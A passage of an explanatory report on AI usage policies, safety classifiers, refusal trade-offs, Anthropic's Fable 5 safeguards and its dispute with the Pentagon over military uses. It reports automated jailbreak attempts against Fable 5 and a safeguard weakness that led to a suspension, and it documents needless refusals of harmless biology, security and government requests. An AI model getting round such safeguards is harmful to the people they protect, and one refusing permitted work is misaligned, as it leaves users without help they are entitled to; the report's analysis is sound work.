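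Anthropic also sets stricter rules for decisions that go against a person. Where the law permits, an insurer may let the model approve a claim in full without human review, but a person has to review a refusal. In criminal justice, Anthropic bars customers from using its models to "make or suggest decisions", including about sentencing. A judge may use Claude for legal research, but not to propose a sentence, even if the judge studies the case and takes responsibility for the result.

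Company rules can be stricter than the law. OpenAI restricts emotion recognition in roughly the same settings as the EU, which are work and school, but Anthropic's ban also applies elsewhere. A call centre that may legally detect anger in its customers' voices could not use Claude to do so unless the customers had agreed or the centre had a medical or safety reason.

### Training the model to decline

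A policy changes a model's answers only if the company also changes the model. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found that many developers rely on *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. If raters rate a refusal above instructions for making a bomb, the model learns to refuse. When Meta trained Llama 2, an earlier downloadable model, the risks it wanted to reduce matched its policy and included crime, hateful activities, and unqualified medical, financial or legal advice.

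The trained model bases its decision on the conversation and any instructions from the business that runs the service. If the person asking about the hospital's software says she works in its IT department, the model can take that into account but usually can't check it.

Training also doesn't make refusals fully reliable. A model that has learned to decline a certain kind of request may still answer an unusual version of it, or decline a harmless question that uses similar words.

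### A filter and some arithmetic

Companies therefore add *classifiers*, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse and can stop the main model from responding. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company writes rules about what to block and allow, turns them into training examples, and trains the classifier on those examples. Anthropic tells users who wonder why their model has changed that, for some models, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories. So a document the user didn't write can trigger a classifier.

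Dangerous requests are rare, so even an accurate filter is usually wrong when it flags something. If 100 of every million requests were dangerous, a filter that caught 95 percent of them and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the rest would stop 95 dangerous requests and flag 9,999 harmless ones. Fewer than 1 in 100 of its flags would be right. At five minutes per flag, employees would need about 840 hours to review them all.

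The same filter's flags would be right far more often if dangerous requests were more common. If 10,000 of the million requests were dangerous, the filter would stop 9,500 of them and flag 9,900 harmless ones, so nearly half its flags would be right.

A classifier typically gives each request a score for how dangerous it looks, and the company chooses a cut-off above which it will act. The table shows what might happen at three cut-offs to the same million requests, 100 of them dangerous. These numbers are also illustrative.

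| Cut-off | Dangerous requests stopped | Dangerous requests missed | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80 | 20 | 1,000 | 7.4% |
| Middle | 95 | 5 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Low | 99 | 1 | 49,995 | 0.2% |

Lowering the cut-off from high to middle stops 15 more dangerous requests, with about 600 extra false alarms for each. Lowering it from middle to low stops only four more, with about 10,000 extra false alarms for each. If a false alarm wastes two minutes of a user's time, this second step takes more than 300 hours of users' time for each additional dangerous request it stops. That would be worthwhile if the request might have led to an epidemic, but not if it was a clumsy attempt at hacking that would have failed anyway.

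When a model refuses harmless requests, the burden falls on the company's own customers, especially those who work in biology or computer security. When it answers dangerous ones, it mostly harms strangers, such as patients whose records a thief wants. Customers can complain or take their business elsewhere, while a patient may never learn that a model was involved. A company that listened only to complaints would therefore refuse too few requests, while one that mainly feared being blamed for a disaster might refuse too many.

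### How Claude Fable 5 handled risky requests

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. It was based on a model that the company had restricted access to in April because of its hacking skills. Anthropic released Fable with deliberately broad filters because it did not want to delay the model until it had precise ones. When a classifier detected a request about cyber-security, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing one, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and Anthropic told the user.

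An answer from a weaker model is usually better than no answer, so this design reduces the harm from each false alarm and lets the company use a lower cut-off. It also changes the purpose of the safeguards, which Anthropic describes as blocking access to the strongest model's level of ability. The filter restricts that ability for anyone it flags, without having to establish what the person wants. A flagged user with a routine security question may still get help, and one with bad intentions gets help, if at all, only from a less dangerous system.

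Anthropic reported that the switch to Opus 4.8 happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, and that Fable 5 made no progress on offensive hacking tasks in tests where nobody tried to evade the safeguards. In a harder internal test, reported by SC Media, an automated attacker kept trying to get the model to complete a hacking task. The attacker succeeded 5.4 percent of the time with Fable 5, compared with 56.6 percent with Opus 4.8. Most of the tasks were simple, and Anthropic had not yet seen the attacker succeed at more realistic ones. People outside the company therefore can't use the 5.4 percent or the other published figures to work out how many dangerous requests get through in ordinary use.

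Anthropic's cut-off for refusing requests has changed. The company suspended Fable 5 for 19 days over a weakness in its safeguards and brought it back on 1 July, according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports that the company sorts cyber activity into four groups to decide what to allow, monitor or block. Monitoring is useful for doubtful requests, because the company can let them through and still look for a pattern later.

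For biology, by contrast, Anthropic loosened its restrictions. On 7 August, it announced that a retrained classifier had sent about 85 percent fewer biology questions to a weaker model in its tests. Users could now ask Fable 5 about lab results and symptoms with far fewer interruptions, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecule design still went to the weaker model.

Anthropic had also tried a safeguard that users could not see. LeoDex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash* reports that the company dropped it after complaints and called it "the wrong tradeoff". A hidden safeguard can be narrower, because people who don't know about it don't try to avoid it. Making the safeguard visible let users know when the company was interfering with their work, but Anthropic had to widen it and warned that it would catch more legitimate work on machine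 learning.

### How many refusals are needless?

On the Wednesday after Fable 5's release, a writer for the newsletter Understanding AI asked it "What is protein?" and got an answer from the weaker model. The newsletter's article *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* says the same question soon received a normal response.

Outside testers measured the problem more systematically. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, found that Fable 5 handed over to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8 percent of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions. Vals AI, another testing company, reported refusals on nearly 100 percent of its biology and cyber-security questions. Test questions don't represent everyday use, and these results date from around the launch, before the August change. But they suggest that in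 biology and cyber-security, the first filters were triggered by the topic rather than by signs of misuse.

Security professionals noticed the same thing. The chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told CSO that his routine work investigating break-ins had triggered the switch. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US complained that ordinary terms such as "CVE", the standard label for a known software flaw, often triggered it.

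The same practitioner mistook Anthropic's 5 percent for a false-positive rate. It is the share of sessions that set off the filter, and a session can contain many requests. If every session had 20 requests and each was equally likely to set off the filter, 5 percent of sessions would mean about 1 request in 390. An average over all sessions also doesn't show who is affected, and a virologist might set off the filter far more often than a novelist.

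The number of needless refusals also depends on what "needless" means. Anthropic counts a false positive when the classifier fires on something outside the range it is supposed to block. A vaccine researcher's question about how a virus infects cells is inside that range, so blocking it counts as correct, even though she means no harm and would consider the refusal needless. The 85 percent reduction suggests that most of the early switches in biology were needless even by Anthropic's standard, since the company now lets Fable 5 answer those questions. It is harder to find out how many of the remaining switches affect people like her, because that depends on what the users intended.

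Anthropic has reasons to block her. It says Fable 5 could significantly help someone trying to develop a biological weapon, and that skilled people with bad intentions know how to make such work look like ordinary research. Legitimate research can also look alarming. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by studying the parts of a snake's venom that make its victims' blood pressure collapse. Bengio and colleagues report that several other companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out meaningful help to novices making biological weapons.

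Anthropic reports fewer false positives from the filters on Fable 5.1 than from those on Fable 5 at launch, though the newer model's safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of the less capable Opus 5.

### Looking at accounts and vetting users

A filter assesses only the text it is given, but a company can also review an account's activity over weeks. That history could expose a poisoner who asks about pumps one day and solvents the next. For its most capable models, Anthropic now keeps all traffic for 30 days, including that of business customers, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. It has promised not to train models on this data and to log every time an employee views it.

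Customers with confidential data may object to any human review. Amazon rules it out for some models that customers run on its servers. AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* promises that its checks are fully automatic and that no person sees what users type or what the model answers. This keeps reviewers from reading a hospital's patient data, but it also means that nobody reads the surrounding conversation when the software makes a mistake.

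Companies can respond in steps to what they find. Anthropic may warn a user, slow down or limit the account, or close it. Its policy states that running into a block "does not by itself indicate a violation", which is sensible because many flags are wrong. Google uses a mix of automated detection and human review, according to a help page on its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. It notifies users when it confirms a violation, may restrict the accounts of repeat offenders, and lets them appeal. OpenAI also accepts appeals. This is more than most companies disclosed in 2023. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found that only three of ten leading developers explained at that time how they enforced their policies, and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them.

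A company can learn a user's purpose by asking for it. Anthropic runs separate verification programmes for security professionals and life scientists, who can apply for access with looser filters. It also released Claude Mythos 5, a version of Fable 5 without the cyber safeguards, to a small group of organisations that defend software and infrastructure. OpenAI grants exceptions to particular partners after considering who they are, what they want to do, what safeguards they have and what they promise. Each exception covers only the approved partner, use and conditions.

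Vetting helps because dangerous requests should be much rarer among people whose employer and work the AI company has confirmed. Nearly every flag among them would be a false alarm, so removing the filter for them loses little protection. The hospital's security team could get the help it needs, and the thief would have to impersonate the team or find an accomplice inside. But a vetted employee can still misuse the model, and could do more damage with fewer safeguards. An independent researcher without a well-known employer may also find it harder to prove a legitimate purpose than a large company.

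Anthropic's policy allows it to negotiate contracts that adapt its restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers, but it still had a dispute with the US military over two uses. Google reserves a broader right to make exceptions where harms are "outweighed by substantial benefits to the public".

### Rules for models that anyone can download

Filters, account reviews and vetting work only while the company runs the model itself. Some developers of downloadable models therefore put their restrictions in the model's licence.

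Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* requires users to follow Meta's acceptable use policy. People who aren't sure whether the terms allow their use can write to Meta, which considers requests for otherwise prohibited uses case by case. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* also made a list of prohibited uses part of the contract for its earlier downloadable models. SIL, an organisation that works with minority languages, wrote a licence meant to prevent companies from exploiting its model without benefiting indigenous communities. The licence restricts commercial use and forbids harmful and discriminatory uses.

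To enforce such a licence, the developer has to find out about the violation, which may happen on a private computer in another country. It then has to identify the person responsible and persuade a court to act. The threat of a lawsuit for breach of contract is also unlikely to deter a criminal who is willing to commit fraud.

A licence has more effect on a business with lawyers, a reputation and money to lose. A bank that wants to build an unlicensed legal adviser on Llama 4 would probably notice the clause about practising a profession. Companies that host downloadable models for others can also apply their own policies and filters. Soon after the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, seven providers were offering it through a single marketplace (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). A restriction on those seven could affect many ordinary customers, although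 anyone with enough hardware could still run the model themselves.

The special terms that Willison quotes from Kimi K3's licence require a business that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in revenue over 12 months to make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. This commercial condition is easier to enforce than a ban on using the model for a particular purpose, because large sellers advertise what they offer.

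Google has moved away from use restrictions for its downloadable models. It released Gemma 4 under the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard software licence that does not limit how people use the software. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) stresses that developers already understand the licence's terms. The old restrictions were hard to enforce, so dropping them may have reduced safety only slightly. But it removes a reason for careful businesses to hesitate, and a ground on which Google could have sued a flagrant abuser.

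### Lists or principles?

Most usage policies are lists that become outdated. In February 2021, OpenAI clarified that customers could not use its models to build "Tweet and Instagram generators". In 2026, Anthropic's list prohibits planting misleading material for AI systems to find when they search for answers, a rule that would have made little sense five years earlier. Drafters can add a new kind of harm only after somebody has thought of it or done it.

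Lee (2026), in *PRISM Risk Signal Framework*, argues that lists of forbidden outputs can never be complete, since each dangerous output can appear in endless wordings and contexts. Lee proposes limiting a model's general priorities instead. Lee gave seven models about 397,000 forced choices, for example between options that favoured different values, and counted how often each value won. In one small model, GPT-5 nano, security won 96.6 percent of the time. Lee would treat a rate above 95 percent as a warning sign, because a model that nearly always puts security first might also favour it over a patient's wishes or a citizen's rights.

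One such limit could cover cases nobody has listed. But Lee chose the thresholds from only seven models, and acknowledges that further tests are needed to show whether these choices predict what a model does in open conversation. The hospital's staff also couldn't tell from a high score for security whether the model will examine their software.

A simpler principle is to weigh the likely harm of an answer against its benefit. A model that applied this well could notice that a series of innocent-looking questions about pumps and solvents was leading toward something harmful, even if no list of prohibited topics mentioned pumps. It could also tell a worried parent which household chemicals are poisonous, which a crude rule against discussing poisons would prevent.

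Refusals are harder to predict when a company relies on a general principle instead of specific rules. A developer who builds a product on a model needs to know that it will still answer the same requests next month, and a user who gets a refusal wants to know which rule she broke. Under a general principle, two nurses could ask about the same overdose in different words and get different responses, with no written rule to settle which was right. The company can also change what it refuses more easily without telling anyone.

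AI companies' plans for managing catastrophic risks are often vague about important decisions. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 of these plans against 65 criteria, some taken from aviation and nuclear power. The best plan scored 34 percent and the median was 18 percent. Many used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for decisions as important as whether to pause development, which made it hard to predict what the company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its commitments. Stelling and colleagues accept that some of this flexibility may be practical while the technology is so uncertain.

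A fixed rule makes most sense where the harm would be enormous and legitimate users lose little, as with instructions for producing a nerve agent. For questions about medicines or software, a fixed rule would either block too many people or miss too many dangerous requests, so the model needs to use some judgment. Companies can make those judgments easier to predict by publishing examples of how they apply a principle, as OpenAI does for political campaigns. A campaign worker who reads them learns that the model may help with slogans for a speech but not with a chatbot for voters. She would still have to guess about cases in between, such as a single leaflet that volunteers print and hand out in large numbers.

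## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon two uses?

A usage policy binds only the customers who accept it. In late 2025, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop its limits on military use of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its limits on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision, and on mass surveillance of Americans. The department then declared the company a risk to national security, and two federal courts have since reached opposite results on whether it could do so.

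### What the military could already do with Claude

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and began using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, in March 2025. That July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

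Anthropic's terms permitted many military uses, including offensive hacking, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) also lists weapons development. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, mentions modelling and simulation too, and presents the company as eager to help democracies defend themselves.

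The military's terms had included the two prohibitions all along, but Anthropic could not enforce them. It could not see what the department typed into Claude, or change or shut down a model the department had already installed, so it had to rely on the department to comply. Separately, a model trained to decline certain requests may decline them whatever the contract allows.

### From "all lawful uses" to a ban

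The dispute began when the department wanted to offer Claude on a new platform, GenAI.mil, and asked Anthropic to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Amodei and Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft clauses from December to March. On 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his staff to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

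Meanwhile, a US military operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January had added to the mistrust. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic gave the court press reports saying it had raised concerns about Claude's role in the operation with Palantir, a defence contractor. Michael wrote that such questioning made him doubt whether Anthropic would let its software keep working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company did not object to that use.

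Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a *supply chain risk*, a label meant for suppliers whose products could expose government systems to sabotage or spying, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. DW reports that Amodei pointed out that one threat implied Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential.

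Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave the military and some others six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade the military's contractors, suppliers and partners to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence.

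Hegseth signed formal designations under two laws on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". Anthropic received notice of the designations the same day.

### Anthropic's two reasons

Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mainly because of reliability. Amodei told the department that Claude could not yet do this work dependably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. Like the weaker of Weizenbaum's two bans, this one is based on what the machine cannot yet do well.

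The objection to surveillance was also partly about reliability, since Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But Amodei's larger point was that AI makes possible surveillance that existing law was not written to address. An analyst who spent an hour on each person's records would need about 170,000 working years to cover 340 million Americans. The government could therefore hold those records legally and most people would still have privacy, because nobody had time to read them. AI could read them all, which would remove that protection without anyone changing or breaking the law.

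Anthropic's stated objection to autonomous weapons weakens as models become more capable and reliable, but its objection to mass surveillance does not, because better models make surveillance easier.

### The department's two reasons

The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes him calling use for "all lawful purposes" a "simple, common-sense request" that would keep Anthropic from putting operations and troops at risk.

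One of the department's reasons was that, as Hegseth argued, the president and the American people should decide how the armed forces operate. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power". Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the department could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. Judge Lin treated this as an offer to be flexible, but having to call a company for permission would look much more like a veto to a commander with minutes to respond to an attack.

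The other reason was that a model built to refuse might fail when soldiers needed it. There was some evidence for this. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that Claude had refused government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence. In 2025, Claude also refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix that, which shows that a supplier can correct unwanted refusals.

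Michael's four-page memorandum went further and warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. The department gave no technical explanation of how Anthropic could do this, and later backed away from the claim that the company had secret access to installed models. It still worried that Anthropic could build unwelcome restrictions into the next version. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute defended the department in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), arguing that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses of a vital product.

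Both sides thus relied on the claim that Claude was unpredictable. Anthropic concluded that the military should keep Claude away from the decision to kill, while the department concluded that it should not depend on Anthropic. The department's conclusion is harder to justify by unpredictability alone, because the government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's view was that Anthropic differed from other developers because it could not be trusted.

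Fortune (2026) suggests that the two sides may have defined "autonomous" and "surveillance" differently, which could explain why the department would not promise to avoid the two uses even if it did not want them. People who sincerely oppose autonomous weapons and mass surveillance could still disagree about whether those terms cover a drone whose software picks which vehicle to hit in an area an officer has approved, or an agency's use of AI to search lawfully acquired location data for everyone who attended a protest. Whoever interpreted the contract would decide whether it allowed these cases. Anthropic complained that the department's final compromise came with legal wording that let the department disregard the safeguards "at will".

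### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, because only the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) can review designations under one of the two laws. Judge Lin, in San Francisco, suspended the government's measures on 26 March. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation, citing an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The table compares the two courts' later rulings.

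| | Judge Lin, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on defence purchasing | Section 4713, from a 2018 supply chain security act |
| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, add malicious functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, add malicious functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
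| Does it require a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Outcome | Anthropic won on most claims | The department won, 2 to 1 |

Judge Lin found that Anthropic did not fit Section 3252's definition of a supply chain risk, and that the government had violated the company's rights to free speech and to a hearing before it was penalised. In her view, the officials had not behaved as if they feared sabotage. They had threatened to compel Anthropic's services, kept negotiating after the ban, and later discussed working with the company on Mythos, its model with exceptional hacking capabilities. She struck down the first designation, Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. But she stressed that the department could choose any AI supplier it liked, and she did not rule on whether Claude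 was fit to control weapons.

In the D.C. Circuit, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, although some reports, including a Bloomberg Law passage that PJ Media reproduces, credit her with the majority opinion.

Katsas reasoned that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude whenever it trains the model to refuse a task. He accepted that the company's intentions were noble, but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic's inability to access installed models did not help its case, because the department would need new versions and could not use systems "trapped in amber". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his concern that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail. The majority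 also allowed Hegseth to break with Anthropic completely instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude.

Henderson thought that "manipulate" should take its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage", and so cover only subversive or deceptive acts. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

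*D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, a law firm commentary in the National Law Review, shows how far the majority's reading could extend. A software company that can cut off customers who don't pay could "deny" the government a product, and one that sends updates could "manipulate" it. Most software suppliers do one or the other. This is a good reason to doubt that Congress meant the law to reach so far, although the phrase "any person" does suggest that it wanted to cover more than foreign enemies.

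The two rulings can coexist because the two laws define a risk differently. Judge Lin applied the narrower law, which concerns an adversary subverting a system, and a supplier that honestly announces its restrictions is not such an adversary. The D.C. Circuit majority read the other law to cover that supplier as a person who manipulates how a product works. The court said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower law.

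The rulings are harder to reconcile on free speech. Judge Lin was also ruling on the social media posts and the ban on all business with Anthropic, which went far beyond removing Claude from military systems. But both courts considered Michael's memorandum, which complained that Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" through the press. Judge Lin took that complaint as direct evidence of retaliation. The D.C. Circuit thought the contract dispute explained the exclusion, and noted that the department had tolerated years of advocacy from Anthropic and kept negotiating even after Amodei published his views.

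### What the label still does

The surviving designation keeps Claude out of the department's systems and out of contractors' work for the department. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that a contractor does not necessarily have to stop using Claude in other work, such as an unrelated commercial business. Other federal agencies may also use it, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

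Anthropic had told Judge Lin that the full set of measures would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its defence-related revenue and reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The D.C. Circuit was sceptical about the damage to Anthropic's reputation, noting that investors had reportedly valued the company at more than $900 billion since the exclusion. A smaller supplier that depended on military contracts might not survive the same treatment, so Anthropic's ability to refuse is weak evidence that others could.

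On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes its argument that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse bases this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the government, which is a small number to predict from.

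### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its own deal with the department on 27 February, hours after the break with Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the agreement included human responsibility for the use of force and prohibitions on domestic mass surveillance. OpenAI (2026) listed three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. It claimed its agreement had more safeguards than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's.

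Other reports said that OpenAI had accepted any lawful use, and the clause it published supports them. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* quotes the clause, which lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with applicable law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. Altman also wrote that the department already reflected OpenAI's principles in law and policy. To that extent, the contract prohibits only unlawful uses, whereas Anthropic wanted to rule out the two uses even where they were lawful.

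*Perfectly Transparent*, by the blogger drew337494, quotes OpenAI's assurance that its contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules as they stand today, so the department would have to follow them even if Congress or the Pentagon later loosened them. This protection would not address Amodei's concern that today's law was already out of date.

The remaining limits are technical. OpenAI runs the models in data centres, not on devices such as drones. It also runs its own classifiers, which it can update, and keeps its staff involved. These controls make some forbidden uses harder but do not prevent them all. A model in a data centre could still choose a target for a drone that has a working radio link.

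The Intercept (2026) objected that OpenAI had offered no proof that its limits would hold, and Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called OpenAI's claim about surveillance "misleading at best". In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge of a rival's contract. Without seeing the full agreement, outsiders can't tell what happens if the department considers a request lawful but OpenAI's classifier blocks it.

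The department's treatment of the two companies also looks inconsistent in light of that question. Anthropic could not see or stop anything the department did with an installed copy of Claude. OpenAI says it can check how the department uses its models and update the filters while they run. If the department mainly feared that a supplier might interfere during an operation, OpenAI seems to have more opportunity to do so. The different treatment makes more sense if the department cared most about who has the final say, because OpenAI had accepted the clause and Anthropic had not.

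Hegseth's January order applies to every supplier, so any other AI company that wants a contract faces the same clause. OpenAI said it had asked the department to offer OpenAI's terms to all AI companies. The department could replace Claude with other companies' models, which limits how much one company's refusal can achieve.

### Lawful or safe?

A use can be lawful but unsafe, since legalizing weapons that choose their own targets would not make a language model any better at telling a soldier from a farmer. A use can also be technically reliable but unlawful, as when software accurately tracks people whom the government has no right to follow. The department's clause requires only that a use be legal. Anthropic wanted to judge uses by whether the model could do the job and whether the job would harm people's freedom even if done well.

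Testing could settle part of the dispute, though not how much surveillance Americans should accept. The department and its cloud providers already evaluate each new version of Claude before approving it, and they could measure how often a model picks the wrong target in realistic exercises. A sensible test would need both Anthropic, which knows its models' weaknesses best, and the department, which knows what a battle requires.

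The two sides also disagreed about who should answer that second kind of question. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, which is a serious argument against letting a supplier set military policy. Katsas made the argument in constitutional terms, writing that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks. But a supplier that declines a job doesn't set policy for anyone else, since the government can buy from another company. Judge Lin and Thayer, who disagreed about nearly everything else, both accepted that Anthropic could criticise the government and that the government could stop buying from Anthropic. The lawsuits were about whether the department could go further and label the company a security risk.

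Voters also can't easily oversee surveillance that their government keeps secret, so an official's assurance that a use is lawful may go unchecked for years. Congress could reduce the dispute by legislating on the two uses. If a law clearly prohibited both, Anthropic could accept "all lawful uses" without giving up either limit, and the department would be following a rule made by elected representatives rather than by a supplier.

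## Why have states not agreed to ban autonomous weapons?

A US law on autonomous weapons would bind only the United States. Governments have discussed international rules in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. In November 2026, its members decided to spend two more years developing an agreement, but left open whether it would be binding.

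Almost every government in these talks says people must keep control over the use of force. But governments mean different things by "control", because a person can control some stages of an attack and not others.

### Five steps in an attack

Before a weapon strikes, a person or a machine has to find an object, identify it, select it as the target and approve the attack. The table shows who typically does each step in three kinds of system that armed forces already use.

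| Step | Missile-defence gun, automatic mode | Homing drone | Target-recommendation system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Radar and software | Operator, through a camera | Software |
| Identifying | Software, from speed and course | Operator | Software |
| Selecting | Software | Operator | Software proposes, officer chooses |
| Approving | Crew, once, by switching on the mode | Operator | Officer |
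| Striking | Software aims and fires | Software steers the last stretch | A separate aircraft or gun crew |

Warships carry guns that can fire automatically because a missile flying just above the waves may leave the crew less than a minute to react. The crew decides beforehand whether to switch on the automatic mode, and can switch it off again. In this mode the gun selects its own targets, but few people object because these are mostly missiles over open water.

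The drone's operator marks one vehicle on a screen, and software follows it even if jamming cuts the radio link. With different software, the same drone could search for and select a vehicle by itself after losing contact, and it would look the same from the outside.

A target-recommendation system does not fire weapons, and an officer approves every strike, though perhaps very quickly. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, citing The Washington Post, the US military used an Anthropic chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran. One officer checking 1,000 targets in a day would have about 86 seconds for each, and ten officers would have about 14 minutes. Anthropic refused to drop its limit on autonomous weapons, but the limit covered only attacks without a human decision, so it did not affect this kind of work.

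A treaty that required a person to guide every strike until impact would forbid the homing drone. One that required a person to select every target would allow the drone but forbid the gun. A treaty that required only a person's approval would allow the recommendation system, even if the officer approved its recommendations very quickly.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon?

*CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), a draft from the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' talks, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon can meet this description even if a person sets the characteristics of its targets in advance, and some weapons that meet it use no AI. As Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, the person who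 activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where.

The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026, according to an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had said shortly before, in a session the United Nations also transcribed, that the definition depends on what a system can do. The group had considered and rejected definitions based on a system's purpose or main function. The missile-defence gun therefore seems to count as autonomous, although navies built it purely for defence.

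In den Bosch also distinguished a specific group of targets from a category of targets. If a commander sends a weapon to destroy one particular column of tanks, the commander has chosen a specific group, and the weapon can fall outside the definition. If the commander sends it to destroy any tank in a valley, the weapon selects which tanks to attack, and the definition covers it.

A definition this broad includes weapons that most governments want to keep, so the main proposals would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the others.

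### What the Red Cross would prohibit

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) promotes international humanitarian law, the rules that protect civilians and wounded or captured soldiers in war. It proposes banning two kinds of autonomous weapon and restricting the rest.

The first prohibition would cover unpredictable weapons, meaning those whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. International humanitarian law already forbids attacks that fail to distinguish soldiers from civilians, and a commander who can't foresee what a weapon will hit can't know whether the attack complies with it.

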